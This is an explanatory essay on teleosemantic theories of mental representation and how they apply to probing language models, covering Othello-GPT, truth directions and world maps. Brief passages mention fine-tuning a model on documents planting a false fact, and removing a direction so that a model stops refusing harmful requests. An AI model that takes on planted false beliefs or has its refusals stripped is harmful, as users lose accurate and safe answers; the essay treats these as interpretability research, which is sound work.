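On Millikan's account, representations also belong to systems in which a rule links each one to its content. The angle and length of a honeybee's dance correspond to the direction and distance of nectar. A dance at an angle that no bee has ever used still has a content, because the rule linking dances to places explains the success of bees that follow the dances. Any theory for language models needs a similar rule that covers new activations, since a model almost never has exactly the same activation for two different prompts.

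In the frog, the visual system is the producer and the mechanism that launches the tongue is the consumer. Frogs have this mechanism because it fed their ancestors, which it could do only when there was food where the tongue landed. The cell's firing therefore means "frog food there, now", and it is false when a pellet triggers it.

The frog's success also required oxygen and gravity, but defenders of Millikan's account say these are not specific to the signal because they were present whether or not the cell fired. Karen Neander raises the harder objection that success also required an uninfected meal and no hungry crow nearby, so the content should include those conditions too. Millikan answers that the frog's eye could not have had the function of producing signals that matched such conditions, because no cue available to it carried the information. This answer partly concedes the view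 that content depends on what the producer can detect.

### Neander: what the producer responds to

Neander built a theory on that idea, in which a sensory system has the function of responding to certain things by going into certain states, and those states represent the things selection shaped the system to respond to. Selection can only favour a sensitivity that some ancestor had. Frogs' eyes are sensitive to size, darkness and movement, but no frog's eye has ever been sensitive to nutritional value. On this view the firing means "small dark moving thing", so a frog that snaps at a pellet has represented it correctly, even though the pellet isn't food.

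Mistakes are still possible, as when frogs with damage to the thalamus, a relay station in the brain, try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs. According to Neander, the content concerns an object and not the light on the retina because the visual system responds to patterns of light *as a means* of responding to objects, and not the other way round.

Paul Pietroski invented a case on which these accounts disagree. Creatures called kimus like seeing red, so they climb a hill each day, which keeps them away from predators that hunt in the valley. The habit spread only because it saved kimus from the predators, which living kimus might not recognize. On Millikan's account, the state that sends a kimu uphill means something like "no predators this way", while on Neander's it means "red". Pietroski notes that kimus would walk into a crowd of predators to reach a red flag, which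 he thinks shows that they represent only the colour.

The disagreement is partly about what content should explain. Neander wants contents that fit the science of vision, which explains how an animal picks out its prey by its visible features. Shea wants contents that explain why behaviour succeeds or fails. A toad that moves to a place full of small dark things that are not food will go hungry, and we can't explain why by saying that it correctly represents each of them as a small dark thing. Both aims are reasonable, but a researcher who wants to know why a model gave a wrong answer is usually asking Shea's question.

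### Shea: task functions and exploited relations

Shea's own theory, varitel semantics, has two main parts. The first is the task function, an outcome that a system produces robustly, from a range of inputs and in varied conditions, and that some process has stabilized. The process may be natural selection, learning from feedback, or the outcome's contribution to an organism's survival. Deliberate design can also give a system a task function, but Shea sets this case aside when explaining where content ultimately comes from, because design depends on the designer's intentions.

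The second part is a relation between internal states and the world that the system exploits to achieve the outcome. The relation may be a correlation or a structural correspondence, like that between a map and a town. If it is a correlation, the state represents the condition whose correlation with it plays an "unmediated" role in explaining how the system achieves its task function. The firing of the frog's cell correlates with small dark things, but this explains successful feeding only if we add that small dark things are often flies. The correlation with flies explains it without that addition, so the cell represents flies. "Fly" and "flying nutritious object" would explain the feeding equally well, however, and Shea accepts that the content is indeterminate between them.

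| Account | What the frog's cell represents | A pellet on a wire | A fly with no food value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dretske | Unsettled between prey and small dark thing | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| Millikan | Frog food | Error | Error |
| Neander | Small dark moving thing | Correct | Correct |
| Shea | Fly or flying nutritious object | Error | Unsettled |

Shea also requires no dedicated consumer, and looks instead at how components together carry out a procedure that achieves the task. In a brain or a transformer, many components may read the same state and pass results to one another, and it is often impossible to say which of them is the consumer. Varitel semantics is therefore easier to apply to a neural network than Millikan's account.

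### Whether gradient descent confers functions

Training by gradient descent repeats one small step very many times. The network processes some examples, a formula scores its outputs with a loss L, and the training program changes each weight w according to

new w = old w − η · ∂L/∂w

The derivative ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss would rise if w increased slightly, and η is a small positive number that controls the size of the change. Each weight therefore moves in the direction that should reduce the loss.

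This is more like learning than ordinary natural selection, because there is only one network and no population of variants leaving different numbers of offspring. Harding observes that selection does act on whole models, since the less successful ones soon become obsolete, but that is too coarse to explain why a model has a particular feature. Some theorists have loosened the notion of selection anyway. Justin Garson argues that a process counts as selection if it keeps some things and discards others, even without copying.

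Shea applies varitel semantics to a trained network, a small 1992 model called ALCOVE that sorts objects into categories. Training replaces weights that lead to wrong answers and keeps those that lead to right ones. Shea holds that this makes correct sorting a task function of the network.

A feature's function depends on what the feature has actually done, and a single training step doesn't establish this because the derivative concerns only what would happen if a weight changed. But once a feature exists, it affects the loss at every later step. If an update weakens a useful feature, the loss goes up and later updates tend to restore it. The finished network therefore has the feature partly because of what the feature did in earlier versions of the network, which is the kind of history the theories require.

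Another worry is that because engineers choose the loss, any resulting content might come from their intentions, as a road sign's meaning does. But engineers choose only the overall target. They usually don't know which features will develop, and a feature persists because it reduces the loss, whatever they intended. The worry would apply to a feature that someone wrote into the weights by hand.

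If training does confer functions, representations will be very common. Tyler Burge objects that teleosemantic theories imply that plants and bacteria have representations, where they explain nothing. ALCOVE is much simpler than a bacterium. Shea answers that representational explanations are worth having wherever they capture real patterns in success and failure, even if some systems offer few such patterns. Accepting this does not commit anyone to saying that ALCOVE has beliefs, because Shea explicitly leaves beliefs and desires out of the theory.

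### Which stage of training counts

A language model first learns to predict large amounts of text (pretraining). Developers then train it further to follow instructions, solve problems or behave in certain ways (fine-tuning). It can also learn a new task from examples in its prompt, without changes to its weights. Harding asks which of these should count as the stabilizing process and leaves the question open.

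Selection favoured the forelimbs of penguins' ancestors for flying, but penguins' flippers are not for flying now. On "modern history" theories, a trait's function therefore depends on recent selection, including selection that merely keeps the trait in place. So a feature that arose in pretraining and survived fine-tuning because it helped the model answer questions has the function of helping it answer questions. If fine-tuning neither used nor changed the feature, its older function may persist or fade, as the function of an emu's wings has faded. Shea allows that stabilization comes in degrees, so we should not expect a sharp boundary.

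Functions from different stages can also conflict. A rat can learn to press a lever that stimulates its brain's reward centres, which gives the pressing a learned function although it does nothing for the rat's survival. Slocum and colleagues' planted facts may create a similar conflict. Pretraining had shaped Llama to predict ordinary recipes, and later training shaped it to predict documents in which cakes bake at 450°F. The states behind that prediction most recently succeeded by matching those documents, so they may correctly represent the documents' claims about ovens rather than misrepresent ovens.

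Learning within the prompt looks harder to fit in, because nothing stabilizes the new state before the model uses it. Millikan's notion of a derived function helps here. A camouflage pattern that no octopus has had before still has a function, which it derives from the function of the mechanism that produced it. Similarly, a state that forms in response to examples in a prompt could derive its function from a mechanism that pretraining built.

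That function can be more or less specific, depending on the learning mechanism. Shea contrasts two kinds of learning in animals. If evolution shaped infants to learn people's faces, then a state that an infant forms on meeting a new person has the function of tracking that person. Classical conditioning is much more general, and a new association has only the function of tracking something useful that correlates with a pattern in the input. Its function becomes more specific when feedback stabilizes the behaviour it guides. Learning from a prompt may resemble either kind, and it probably differs from case to case. When a model works as an agent, its prompt comes to include the results of its actions. If successful actions become more likely to recur later in the same run, the process is close to learning from feedback.

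### What next-word prediction makes a feature about

Pretraining scores a model only on the probability it gives to the next token, but the features it produces need not all be about the next token. In ALCOVE, each node in the middle layer responds to one individual object. Its activation also raises the probability that the object belongs to category A and that the network will put it in box A. Shea holds that the node represents the individual. The network goes from visible features to an individual and then to a category, and saying that both the middle and the output layers represent categories would leave out the middle step. Likewise, when a language model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", it may use a state that represents the subject as plural before it chooses the verb.

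Truth is more difficult, because in pretraining a prediction succeeds when it matches the text, whether or not the text is true. Suppose a certain sentence ends with a popular myth in 70% of the documents where it appears and with the fact in the other 30%. A model that gives the myth a probability of 0.7 and the fact 0.3 has an average loss of about 0.88 bits, the lowest possible if it has no other information about which ending will follow. A model that gives the fact 0.9 and the myth 0.1 has an average loss of about 2.37 bits. Training will move the second model's probabilities towards those of the first.

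If the state behind the myth represents the myth as true, then it is false on exactly those occasions when it leads to a successful prediction. On Millikan's and Shea's accounts, correct representation is supposed to explain success, so "people write this" is a better candidate for the state's content. Shea's rough test is to ask which correlation would most improve performance if it were stronger and most damage it if it were weaker. Here, a stronger correlation with the fact would make performance worse. Neander's account leads to a similar result for a different reason, which is that the network can respond only to text and to whatever influenced the text, such as the writer's opinions, mood or native language.

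But pretraining can also favour a state that tracks the fact itself. Textbooks mostly state the fact, while gossip sites mostly repeat the myth. A network with one state that tracks which answer is correct and another that tracks how reliable the source is could combine them to predict both kinds of document better than a network that tracked only how often each answer appears overall. The first state would then represent the fact much as ALCOVE's middle nodes represent individuals. It could also misrepresent the fact, because if it picked out the wrong answer, the network would predict textbooks badly and the error would explain why. To determine what a truth-tracking feature represents, we therefore need to know how the network arrives at its predictions, not just that it was trained to predict the next word.

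Fine-tuning changes what counts as success. When the reward depends on a program that checks answers to mathematical problems, the model succeeds by being correct. When it depends on human raters, the model succeeds by getting their approval, and truth matters only as far as they can recognize it. A feature shaped by human ratings might be about truth or about what raters accept, much as the frog's cell might be about food or about small dark things. Training a probe on statements that the raters would judge correctly cannot show which. Landau and Keren doubt that it makes sense to assess a state's content without specifying a task, and examples like this support them.

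### Systems without a history

Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by chance, producing an exact physical copy of him. This Swampman talks and behaves as Davidson would. But it has no evolutionary history and has never learned anything, so on standard teleosemantic theories it has no beliefs and perceives nothing. Many people find this absurd and think what a state represents should depend on how the system is now.

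The corresponding case for AI is a random number generator that happens to produce the exact weights of a trained model. The two networks would give the same outputs, and every probe would score the same on both. If content depends on history, only the trained network would represent anything.

Millikan and Neander compare content to water. Nothing could be water without being H₂O, even though people could imagine otherwise before they knew chemistry. They argue that a belief's history is likewise part of its nature, so our intuitions about Swampman, a chance duplicate of a person with no such history, are no guide to whether he has beliefs. David Papineau instead replies that teleosemantics is about what beliefs are in the actual world, so an imaginary exception doesn't matter.

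Shea tries to explain why history matters with an example of two swamp monkeys. One reaches for any grape it sees, and the other always reaches 15 degrees to the right of the grape. When they first appear, nothing makes one monkey's reach a success and the other's a failure. Once the first has eaten some grapes, and this has kept it alive and reinforced its habit, its later reaches can count as successes or failures. Content would then require only a short period of interaction, not millions of years of evolution.

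Landau and Keren take this to show that AI systems can represent things although they did not evolve. This seems right for trained models. But on Shea's account the randomly generated network, unlike the monkeys, would never represent anything, even if it answered questions as well as its twin for years. Its weights stay fixed, and Shea's provision about staying alive covers only organisms. Those who cannot accept this may prefer theories on which function does not depend on history, such as Bence Nanay's, on which a trait's function is what *would* contribute to an organism's fitness. Shea objects that almost any effect would contribute to fitness in some circumstances, so traits would have far too many functions.

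In practice, nobody deploys randomly generated networks that happen to work. An ordinary copy of a model raises no difficulty either, because its weights come from what the original learned. But if what a feature represents depends at all on its history, researchers cannot establish it from weights and activations alone; they also need to know what the training rewarded.

### Indeterminate content

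Fodor argued that functions cannot solve the disjunction problem. If every small dark moving thing in the frog's habitat were a fly, and every fly a small dark moving thing, snapping at one would be exactly as adaptive as snapping at the other, so we could describe the function either way. The usual reply is that selection is a causal process, and that flies helped frogs survive because they were nutritious, not because they were small and dark.

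This reply leaves a second problem, because selection usually works through a chain of causes. In Neander's example, an altered form of haemoglobin increased antelopes' uptake of oxygen, which let them move to higher ground, where they found richer pasture and became healthier. Selection favoured the haemoglobin for all of these effects, so any of them could be its function. The frog's cell belongs to a similar chain, from small dark things to prey to nutrition, and theorists have different reasons for choosing one link as what the cell represents.

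Philosophers have not agreed on which link is right. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* (Artiga, 2020) lists more than a dozen attempts to solve the problem and describes a consensus that none is convincing. The blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* recounts a conversation with three philosophers connected with Rutgers University, long a centre of this research, who treated it as accepted wisdom that the whole project had failed. The post disagrees and says the theories had made important progress.

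Shea responds that a simple system should have somewhat indeterminate content. A frog, for example, does not need to distinguish flies from flying food. In a larger system, how we interpret one component limits how we can interpret the others. Shea discusses a part of the monkey brain used to judge either the colour or the motion of moving dots, depending on the task. One state might represent that most of the dots are red or that red is the predominant colour on the screen. Another state registers what the monkey must judge to get its reward, and is ambiguous in the same way. The monkey's choices make sense only if we interpret the two states in matching ways.

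A language model has far more interacting parts than a frog's reflex, so its features may have more definite contents. To find out, researchers would need to know what the later layers do with each feature, which is why Landau and Keren think the question of content depends on research into networks' internal mechanisms.

### Features that arise as by-products

Training can leave a network with features that never helped it, just as hearts make a noise that is not their function. In Ravichander and colleagues' experiment, a probe could decode the letter *c* even though it had no bearing on the answer. Shea calls such features side effects, which may regularly accompany a task function without being what a process such as training stabilized. On all the accounts above, a state that is only a side effect has no content, however well a probe can decode it.

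On these accounts, a by-product that the network doesn't use is not a representation, even if it carries information the network might use one day. This may seem too strict, but the peanut-detecting state in Dretske's example also had no function until learning connected it to movement. Similarly, if fine-tuning causes later layers to rely on a by-product, it can become a representation even though the feature itself has not changed.

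A probe gives the same reading before and after such a change, so detecting the change requires intervening on the feature, as in Harding's proposed tests of use and misrepresentation. The truth directions that Ghosh removed may be by-products in role-play but still have a function elsewhere.

Dretske, Millikan, Neander and Shea all require a connection between what a state does now and why the system has it. A feature therefore does not count as a representation just because altering it has a large effect on the output. A feature might regularly push a model towards a wrong answer because of an accident in how its weights ended up, without ever having helped to reduce the loss. Training would then not have kept the feature for that effect.

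## Standing in for what is absent

The frog's cell fires only while something small and dark is moving in front of the frog. Some philosophers see no need to call this representation, because the fly is present and can guide the tongue itself. They reserve the word for states that stand in for something the system cannot currently detect. Correlation does little to explain how people plan meals they have not yet cooked or remember friends who have died. Baker and colleagues point out that it is unclear what sensory data an imagined scene could depend on.

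### Haugeland's conditions

John Haugeland set out this stronger demand in the 1991 essay "Representational Genera". Any system that pursues an end, such as staying alive, has to adjust its behaviour to its surroundings. If the relevant feature of those surroundings always produces a signal when the system needs to adjust, that signal can guide the behaviour. Haugeland's example is a plant whose leaves follow the sun. The plant doesn't need to represent the sun's position, because sunlight steers the leaves directly.

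For Haugeland, a system that uses representations has to coordinate its behaviour with features that are not reliably present to it, by having something else stand in for them and guide the behaviour. This stand-in must also belong to a general scheme, in which a range of related states can stand in for a range of related things. A knot in a handkerchief that reminds its owner of one errand does not belong to such a scheme, but a written list does, because it can hold any errand. As the blog post *Haugeland on Representational Genera* explains, Haugeland's essay is mainly about kinds of scheme. He starts from language-like schemes and asks whether distributed representation, which researchers usually attribute to neural networks, is a kind of its own.

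Haugeland's requirement would exclude much of what probes find in language models. A French prompt is visibly in French throughout, so a direction that responds to French text is not standing in for anything absent. But when a model completes "The capital of Poland is", the answer is not in the prompt, so something inside the model has to supply it.

The demand that the represented thing be absent may seem too strict, since we ordinarily say that a person looking at a cup represents the cup. A common weaker version requires only that the state could still guide behaviour if the cup disappeared. William Bechtel goes further, counting a state as a stand-in even while the thing it stands for controls it, as in the governor of a steam engine.

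### Representation-hungry problems

Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio used a similar idea in "Doing Without Representing?" (1994), a reply to researchers who explained intelligent behaviour without representations. They accepted that walking or avoiding walls might need none, but thought such tasks were too easy a test. They called other problems "representation-hungry". Some of these involve things that are absent, imaginary or merely possible, such as what would happen if a bridge closed tomorrow. Others involve properties whose instances share no simple physical feature. For example, someone asked to pick out the valuable objects in a room may choose a stamp, a ring and an old violin. To do this reliably, a system must group inputs that look very different and distinguish between inputs that look alike. It is hard to see how it could do this without an internal state that all the valuable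 objects produce.

Truth is another such property. True sentences share no particular words or grammar, so a model that responds to truth across many subjects probably has internal states that group true sentences together. This is a reason to look for a truth direction.

### Emulators

Rick Grush developed a more detailed account of how a stand-in could work. When the brain sends a command to the arm, news of the resulting movement takes a noticeable fraction of a second to come back, which is too slow for fine control. Grush proposed that the brain also sends a copy of the command to an internal model of the arm, called an emulator, which predicts the feedback at once. In simplified form, the emulator repeats two steps:

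prediction = F(last estimate, command)

new estimate = prediction + K × (observation − prediction)

F describes how commands change the arm's position, and K, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far an observation corrects the prediction. A ship's navigator can use the same method. If the ship was at kilometre 40 an hour ago and has been sailing at 10 kilometres an hour, the prediction is kilometre 50. If a landmark sighting gives kilometre 52 and K is 0.25, the new estimate is kilometre 50.5. In thick fog there is no observation, so K is 0 and the navigator relies on the prediction alone.

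The brain can also run the emulator with K at 0 while the arm stays still. Grush explains imagined movement and some planning this way. The emulator's state then stands in for a position the arm is not in. The emulator also has the range Haugeland asked for, because F applies to any position and any command.

### Firing pins and maps

In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), William Ramsey posed what he called the job description challenge. Anyone who calls an internal state a representation must explain what the state does that makes it one, beyond causing other things to happen. Ramsey's main target is the receptor, a state that reliably responds to some condition and triggers a reaction. A gun's firing pin fits this description, since it moves forward when someone pulls the trigger and sets off the cartridge. But saying the pin represents the pull of the trigger explains nothing further,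 because the pin is just a relay. Ramsey thinks the same is true of edge-detecting cells in the brain, if all we know is that they respond to edges and pass their activity on. Dretske adds that learning gave the state its role because of what it indicates, but this does not help, since gunsmiths also install the pin because it moves when the trigger does.

Showing that a feature represents something, rather than just affecting behavior, is a serious challenge for probing. Suppose a probe finds a direction that is active for harmful requests, and the model stops refusing such requests when researchers remove the direction. The experiment shows that the direction contributes to refusals, but it doesn't show that the direction represents harmfulness, just as a gun's failure to fire without its firing pin doesn't show that the pin represents anything.

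Ramsey's example of a genuine representation is the map. In a case adapted from Robert Cummins, a car with no driver has to get through an S-shaped track. One design puts rods on the bumper that turn the wheels when they touch the walls. Another connects the steering to a pin that travels along an S-shaped groove in a card as the car advances. The rods are relays, but the groove guides the car without any contact with the walls, and it works only because its shape matches the track's. If the groove bends too early, the car crashes, and the natural explanation is that the groove misrepresented the track.

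Critics doubt that indicators and maps differ so sharply. The metal strip in a thermostat bends further as the room gets warmer, so the order of its positions matches the order of temperatures. The thermostat depends on this match, so even a simple indicator has some of the structure of a map. Gregory Nirshberg and Lawrence Shapiro conclude that indicators and maps differ only in degree. Alex Morgan points to the daily clocks inside plants, which match the cycle of day and night and prepare the plant for dawn. These clocks seem to qualify as maps of a sort, so Morgan doubts that having such maps is what distinguishes minds.

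Others defend indicators by appealing to their role in a larger system. A firing pin has one cause and one effect, which leaves nothing for its content to explain. An indicator in a brain may respond to many cues for the same thing and affect many kinds of behaviour, and its content then explains what these have in common. This seems to be the better reply, and it also gives researchers something to look for. A direction that affects only refusals is closer to a firing pin than one that affects how a model answers questions, writes stories and makes plans.

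### What makes a correspondence count

A map matches its territory in its relations, and we can define this match exactly. Take a set of internal states with a relation R between them, and a set of things in the world with a relation S. A structural correspondence is a mapping f from the states to the things such that, for any two states a and b,

R(a, b) if and only if S(f(a), f(b))

The two relations need not be alike. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) gives the example of place cells in a rat's hippocampus, each of which is most active in one location. Cells for adjacent locations tend to have strong excitatory connections, so the strength of a connection in the brain corresponds to nearness in the rat's surroundings.

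Such correspondences are far too easy to find. Suppose four towns lie along a road in the order A, B, C, D. We can pair any four neurons with the towns at random and define a relation R that holds between two neurons whenever their towns are neighbours. R is only a list of pairs, but it satisfies the definition. The same method works with four teacups in place of the neurons, or the first four notes of a scale in place of the towns. The mathematician Max Newman made this point against Bertrand Russell in 1928. Any set with enough members can have any structure we like, unless we restrict which relations count.

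If we allow only relations that matter physically, such as distances between activations, there are fewer correspondences, but some will still hold by chance. Most theorists therefore add that the system must exploit the correspondence. Williams, following Shea, divides this into two requirements. First, the system's processing must be causally sensitive to the relation between its internal states. The colours of neurons might happen to match the order of something outside the brain, but nothing in the brain responds to those colours. Second, the system's success must depend on how closely the correspondence holds. Distances between states of a frog's brain might match distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but this could not explain how the frog catches flies.

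Place cells may meet both requirements. In several models of how mammals plan routes, the brain runs the network of place cells offline and uses its connections to find the shortest way to a goal. The connections then stand in for places that the animal cannot see.

### A network that never saw a board

Othello-GPT is the best-studied case of looking for such a map in a network trained on sequences. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap a straight line of one or more opposing discs between two of the player's own. The trapped discs change colour, so a disc can flip many times after it is placed.

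In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, with eight layers and activations of 512 numbers, on lists of Othello moves such as "E3, D3, C4". Its vocabulary was 60 square names, and it was given no information that the squares formed a grid or that discs had colours. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorization, the researchers trained another copy without any game that began with C5, one of the four possible openings. This copy's error rate was 0.02%.

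*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the puzzle with the example of a crow that calls out legal moves in your game without seeing the board. You discover that the crow has arranged two kinds of seeds in a grid that matches the exact position. It seems to track the game and base its calls on the seeds. To check, you could move a seed and see whether the calls change.

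Li and colleagues did the equivalent. They first trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on more than 20% of squares at every layer, not much better than on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer got the error down to 1.7%, compared with about 26% for the untrained network. The researchers then edited the activations with the same gradient method that trains a network, but adjusted the activation h and left the weights alone:

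new h = h − α · ∂L/∂h

Here L is the probe's loss when the target is a board with one disc flipped, and α sets the size of each step. They repeated the edit at each later layer, because otherwise the network partly restored the original board from information it had computed earlier. Then they counted the legal moves on the altered board that the network failed to predict and the illegal moves that it predicted.

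Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had failed because of their labels. The network represents discs as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move, more than as black or white. Let m be +1 for a disc of the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let p be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. A disc is black when m × p = +1, and no weighted sum of m and p can reproduce that product in all four cases. Linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy with the "mine" and "yours" labels, compared with about 75% with the black and white ones. The researchers could then edit the network's representation of the board by simply adding a probe's direction to the activations.

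| Edit | Average errors without the edit | Average errors after it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc, gradient method, ordinary positions | 2.68 | 0.12 | Li and colleagues |
| Flip a disc, gradient method, positions that legal play cannot reach | 2.59 | 0.06 | Li and colleagues |
| Flip a disc by adding a direction | 2.72 | 0.10 | Nanda and colleagues |
| Erase a disc by adding a direction | 2.73 | 0.02 | Nanda and colleagues |

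The strongest evidence comes from positions that legal play cannot reach. No sequence of moves in the training data leads to them, so the network could not have learned which moves usually come next. Its predictions still followed the rules of Othello for the edited board, which suggests that it computes legal moves from the state of the board.

It is less clear whether the board counts as absent. The network always has the full list of moves, which determines the position, so in one sense nothing is missing. But many different move lists leave the same player holding a given square, and those lists have little else in common, so Othello-GPT's task is representation-hungry in the same way as picking out valuable objects. The 20 million games also had no physical board, because a program generated them, so if the network has a map, it is a map of an abstract position.

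### How the network reads its board

Any one of the directions that Nanda and colleagues found could still be a relay, since it responds to the state of a square and affects the output. The whole set would be a map if the model's processing depended on how the squares relate to one another. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) give evidence that it does in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. They tried to predict each neuron's activation from short rules about the board, such as that C0 is empty, D1 is theirs and E2 is mine, a diagonal pattern that makes C0 a legal move. Such rules worked well for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5.

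They then switched off the neurons for one pattern and compared positions where that pattern made a square legal with positions where another pattern did. For squares away from the centre, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the first group and 0.76% of the second. The neurons therefore do roughly what their rules describe, but the effect is modest, which suggests that other mechanisms contribute. The network combines squares in a line, and it would fail at its task if it combined the wrong ones. This looks like an exploited correspondence, with the lines of the board built into the connections between directions and neurons.

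A second correspondence involves the layout of the board, but its role is uncertain. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, found that they could build the 192 directions, one for each square and state, from one list of numbers per square and another per state. About 60% of the nearest neighbours of a square's list belonged to squares that touch that square on the board. The distance between squares in rows and columns explained 54% of the variation in how similar their lists were, compared with 24% in a control that used random codes for the same boards. But Lee and colleagues do not claim that the network uses these lists. Their successful edits changed who held a square, and did not test whether anything depends on how close two squares' lists are.

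### Later doubts about Othello-GPT

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, asked how much of the board someone could guess without tracking flips. A classifier given only who had placed each disc got 80% of squares right, while the linear probe for black and white got only 74%, so that probe's score is no evidence that the model represents the board. The "mine" and "yours" probe got 99%, against 81% for a classifier without flips. By Garg's measure, it closed 92% of the gap between that classifier and a perfect score. The activations therefore reflect the flips, which are the hardest part of the board to track.

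The network's predictions may depend only partly on the board, even when the board can be decoded. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often had correct move predictions at an earlier layer than the complete board. As the board fills up, more of the empty squares become legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough to find them. Yet editing the network's internal board worked late in the game, reducing the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The network probably has several ways to find legal moves and uses them together.

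The choice of training games also matters. Li and colleagues trained another version on only about 140,000 championship games, and its top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes earlier work by Keyon Vafa and colleagues in which a network trained on championship games would predict a move after one opening but reject it after another that led to the same board. It also produced mostly invalid games when the researchers replaced a small share of its moves with other legal ones. A network that tracked the board accurately would treat the same position the same way however it was reached, so this version represents the board poorly at best. For the network trained on random games, Cao and colleagues found that linear probes can tell legal moves from illegal ones and distinguish between kinds of violation, but they left it to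 future work to test whether these signals affect what the network does.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether networks use the board when learning new tasks. They gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained each network further on a small sample. A network that organized its knowledge around boards should then give the same answer to different move lists that lead to the same board. A transformer trained on Othello did this no better than one that started from random weights (0.703 and 0.708 on a scale where 1 is perfect), and it was worse at telling different boards apart. In another experiment, they trained networks to reconstruct the board. Even when the reconstructed board was wrong, it often allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true board. Vafa and colleagues conclude that such networks often recover only "enough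 of" the board to find the legal moves.

This is compatible with the editing experiments. Every edit changed the legal moves, so the experiments could not show whether the network's predictions depend on differences that leave the legal moves unchanged. How a network learns a new task is also a separate question from how it performs the old one. But if a state's content depends on what explains the network's success, some of Othello-GPT's states may represent which squares are playable, and only approximately who holds each disc.

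Two other studies suggest that the result extends beyond one network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that all of them learned very similar features of the board. This similarity is evidence that the features correspond to the board, but it does not show that the models use that correspondence. *MetaOthello* (2026) edited the representation of the board in networks trained on more than one version of the rules. Directions from a probe for the ordinary game could also edit the board in a variant, and they worked about as well there even when the two games' probes were only moderately similar. The networks thus seem to reuse much of their representation of the board across games, and the similarity of two directions is a poor guide to whether they have the same effect.

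### Content about the world or about text

Large language models also contain structures that resemble maps. One study that Williams discusses found that three older models' activations for words such as "violet" and "olive" were arranged somewhat like the colours themselves. In another, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark decoded the locations of places and the dates of events from Llama-2.

These models have only processed text. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated the difficulty with an imagined octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages. It may use the word "coconut" appropriately, but it has never encountered one, so it is unclear how any of its states could be about coconuts. Correlation does little to explain this, because people often write about coconuts that are absent or imaginary. Structural correspondence looks more promising, since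 a map can be accurate even if its maker has never visited the place.

But the patterns of word use in a language may themselves resemble the world. Writers mention "turquoise" in many of the same contexts as "blue", so a network that had learned only how people use colour words would, as a side effect, also seem to have a map of colours. The spelling of place names also carries some geographic information. Garg found that short strings of letters explained 61% of the variation in the coordinates of places around the world. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes did considerably better than that, but for places in New York City they did little or no better than spelling. This comparison rules out spelling as the whole explanation of the world map, but it doesn't rule out an explanation based on which names tend to appear together.

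Williams argues that the answer depends on which correspondence the model exploits. There is some evidence that models are sensitive to relations between activations. Jack Merullo and colleagues found that some models answer a question about Poland's capital by adding a particular vector to the activation for "Poland". When the researchers added the same vector in other prompts, it turned "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu", though in 37% of cases it had no effect.

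This leaves open what the relation between a country's activation and its capital's is about. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and most writers had not yet noticed. A model that still answered "Warsaw" would be wrong about Poland but right about what people write. Williams, like Shea, holds that the training history determines which of these counts as success, while Harding lets the researcher stipulate the task. But the training history does not settle what the relation is about, since tracking the real capitals could also help a model predict text.

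Williams therefore proposes an experiment to test which map a model uses. People may mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, so the map of real capitals differs from the map of common pairings. Researchers could adjust the activations to fit one map more closely, then the other, and see which adjustment improves the model's performance more. Performance would mean producing probable text for a model with only pretraining, and giving true answers for one that has also learned from human ratings.

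In the nearest existing experiment, from 2023, Yida Chen and colleagues shifted two models' activations for city names. Shifts away from a city's true coordinates made the models much worse at naming its country, and shifts towards them helped slightly, so location, or something closely tied to it, affected the answers. But both models had only been pretrained, so by Williams's standard the researchers should have scored them on probable text, not correct geography. The experiment also did not vary the fit to patterns in text, so it cannot show which of the two maps the models were using.

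## Behaviour without representations: Brooks and the dynamicists

In the 1980s Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, began to argue that most intelligent behaviour does not require internal states that stand in for what the system cannot detect. Planning a route, or working out an Othello position from a list of moves, seems to require such states, but an animal that is looking for food or avoiding a collision can usually sense what it needs to know. Brooks built robots to find out how much a machine could do in the same way. In the 1990s a group of philosophers and cognitive scientists, the dynamicists, reached a similar view by describing minds with the mathematics of dynamical systems, in which quantities change over time and affect one another. Many of them doubted that such descriptions needed to mention representations. Both groups' examples are hard cases for anyone who interprets probes,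 because an observer can decode a good deal from these machines and can easily credit them with beliefs and goals.

### Robots built in layers

Earlier mobile robots worked in stages. Shakey, developed in California in the late 1960s, used its sensors to build a model of the room, planned a path through the model and then followed the plan. Brooks divided the work by behaviour instead. In his "subsumption architecture", each layer of control connects sensing to action and produces a complete behaviour. Engineers get one layer working before they add the next, which can override it.

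Brooks's first robot of this kind, Allen, had a ring of sonar sensors and three layers. The lowest layer, "avoid", keeps the robot from hitting things. One small program stops the motors if something is directly ahead. Another treats each sonar reading as a push away from an obstacle:

push = −Σ uᵢ / dᵢ²

dᵢ is the distance in metres to an obstacle, and uᵢ is an arrow of length 1 pointing towards it. A wall half a metre to the left gives a push of 4 to the right, and a wall one metre to the right gives a push of 1 to the left, so the robot moves right. With only this layer, Allen stays in open space and retreats when people approach.

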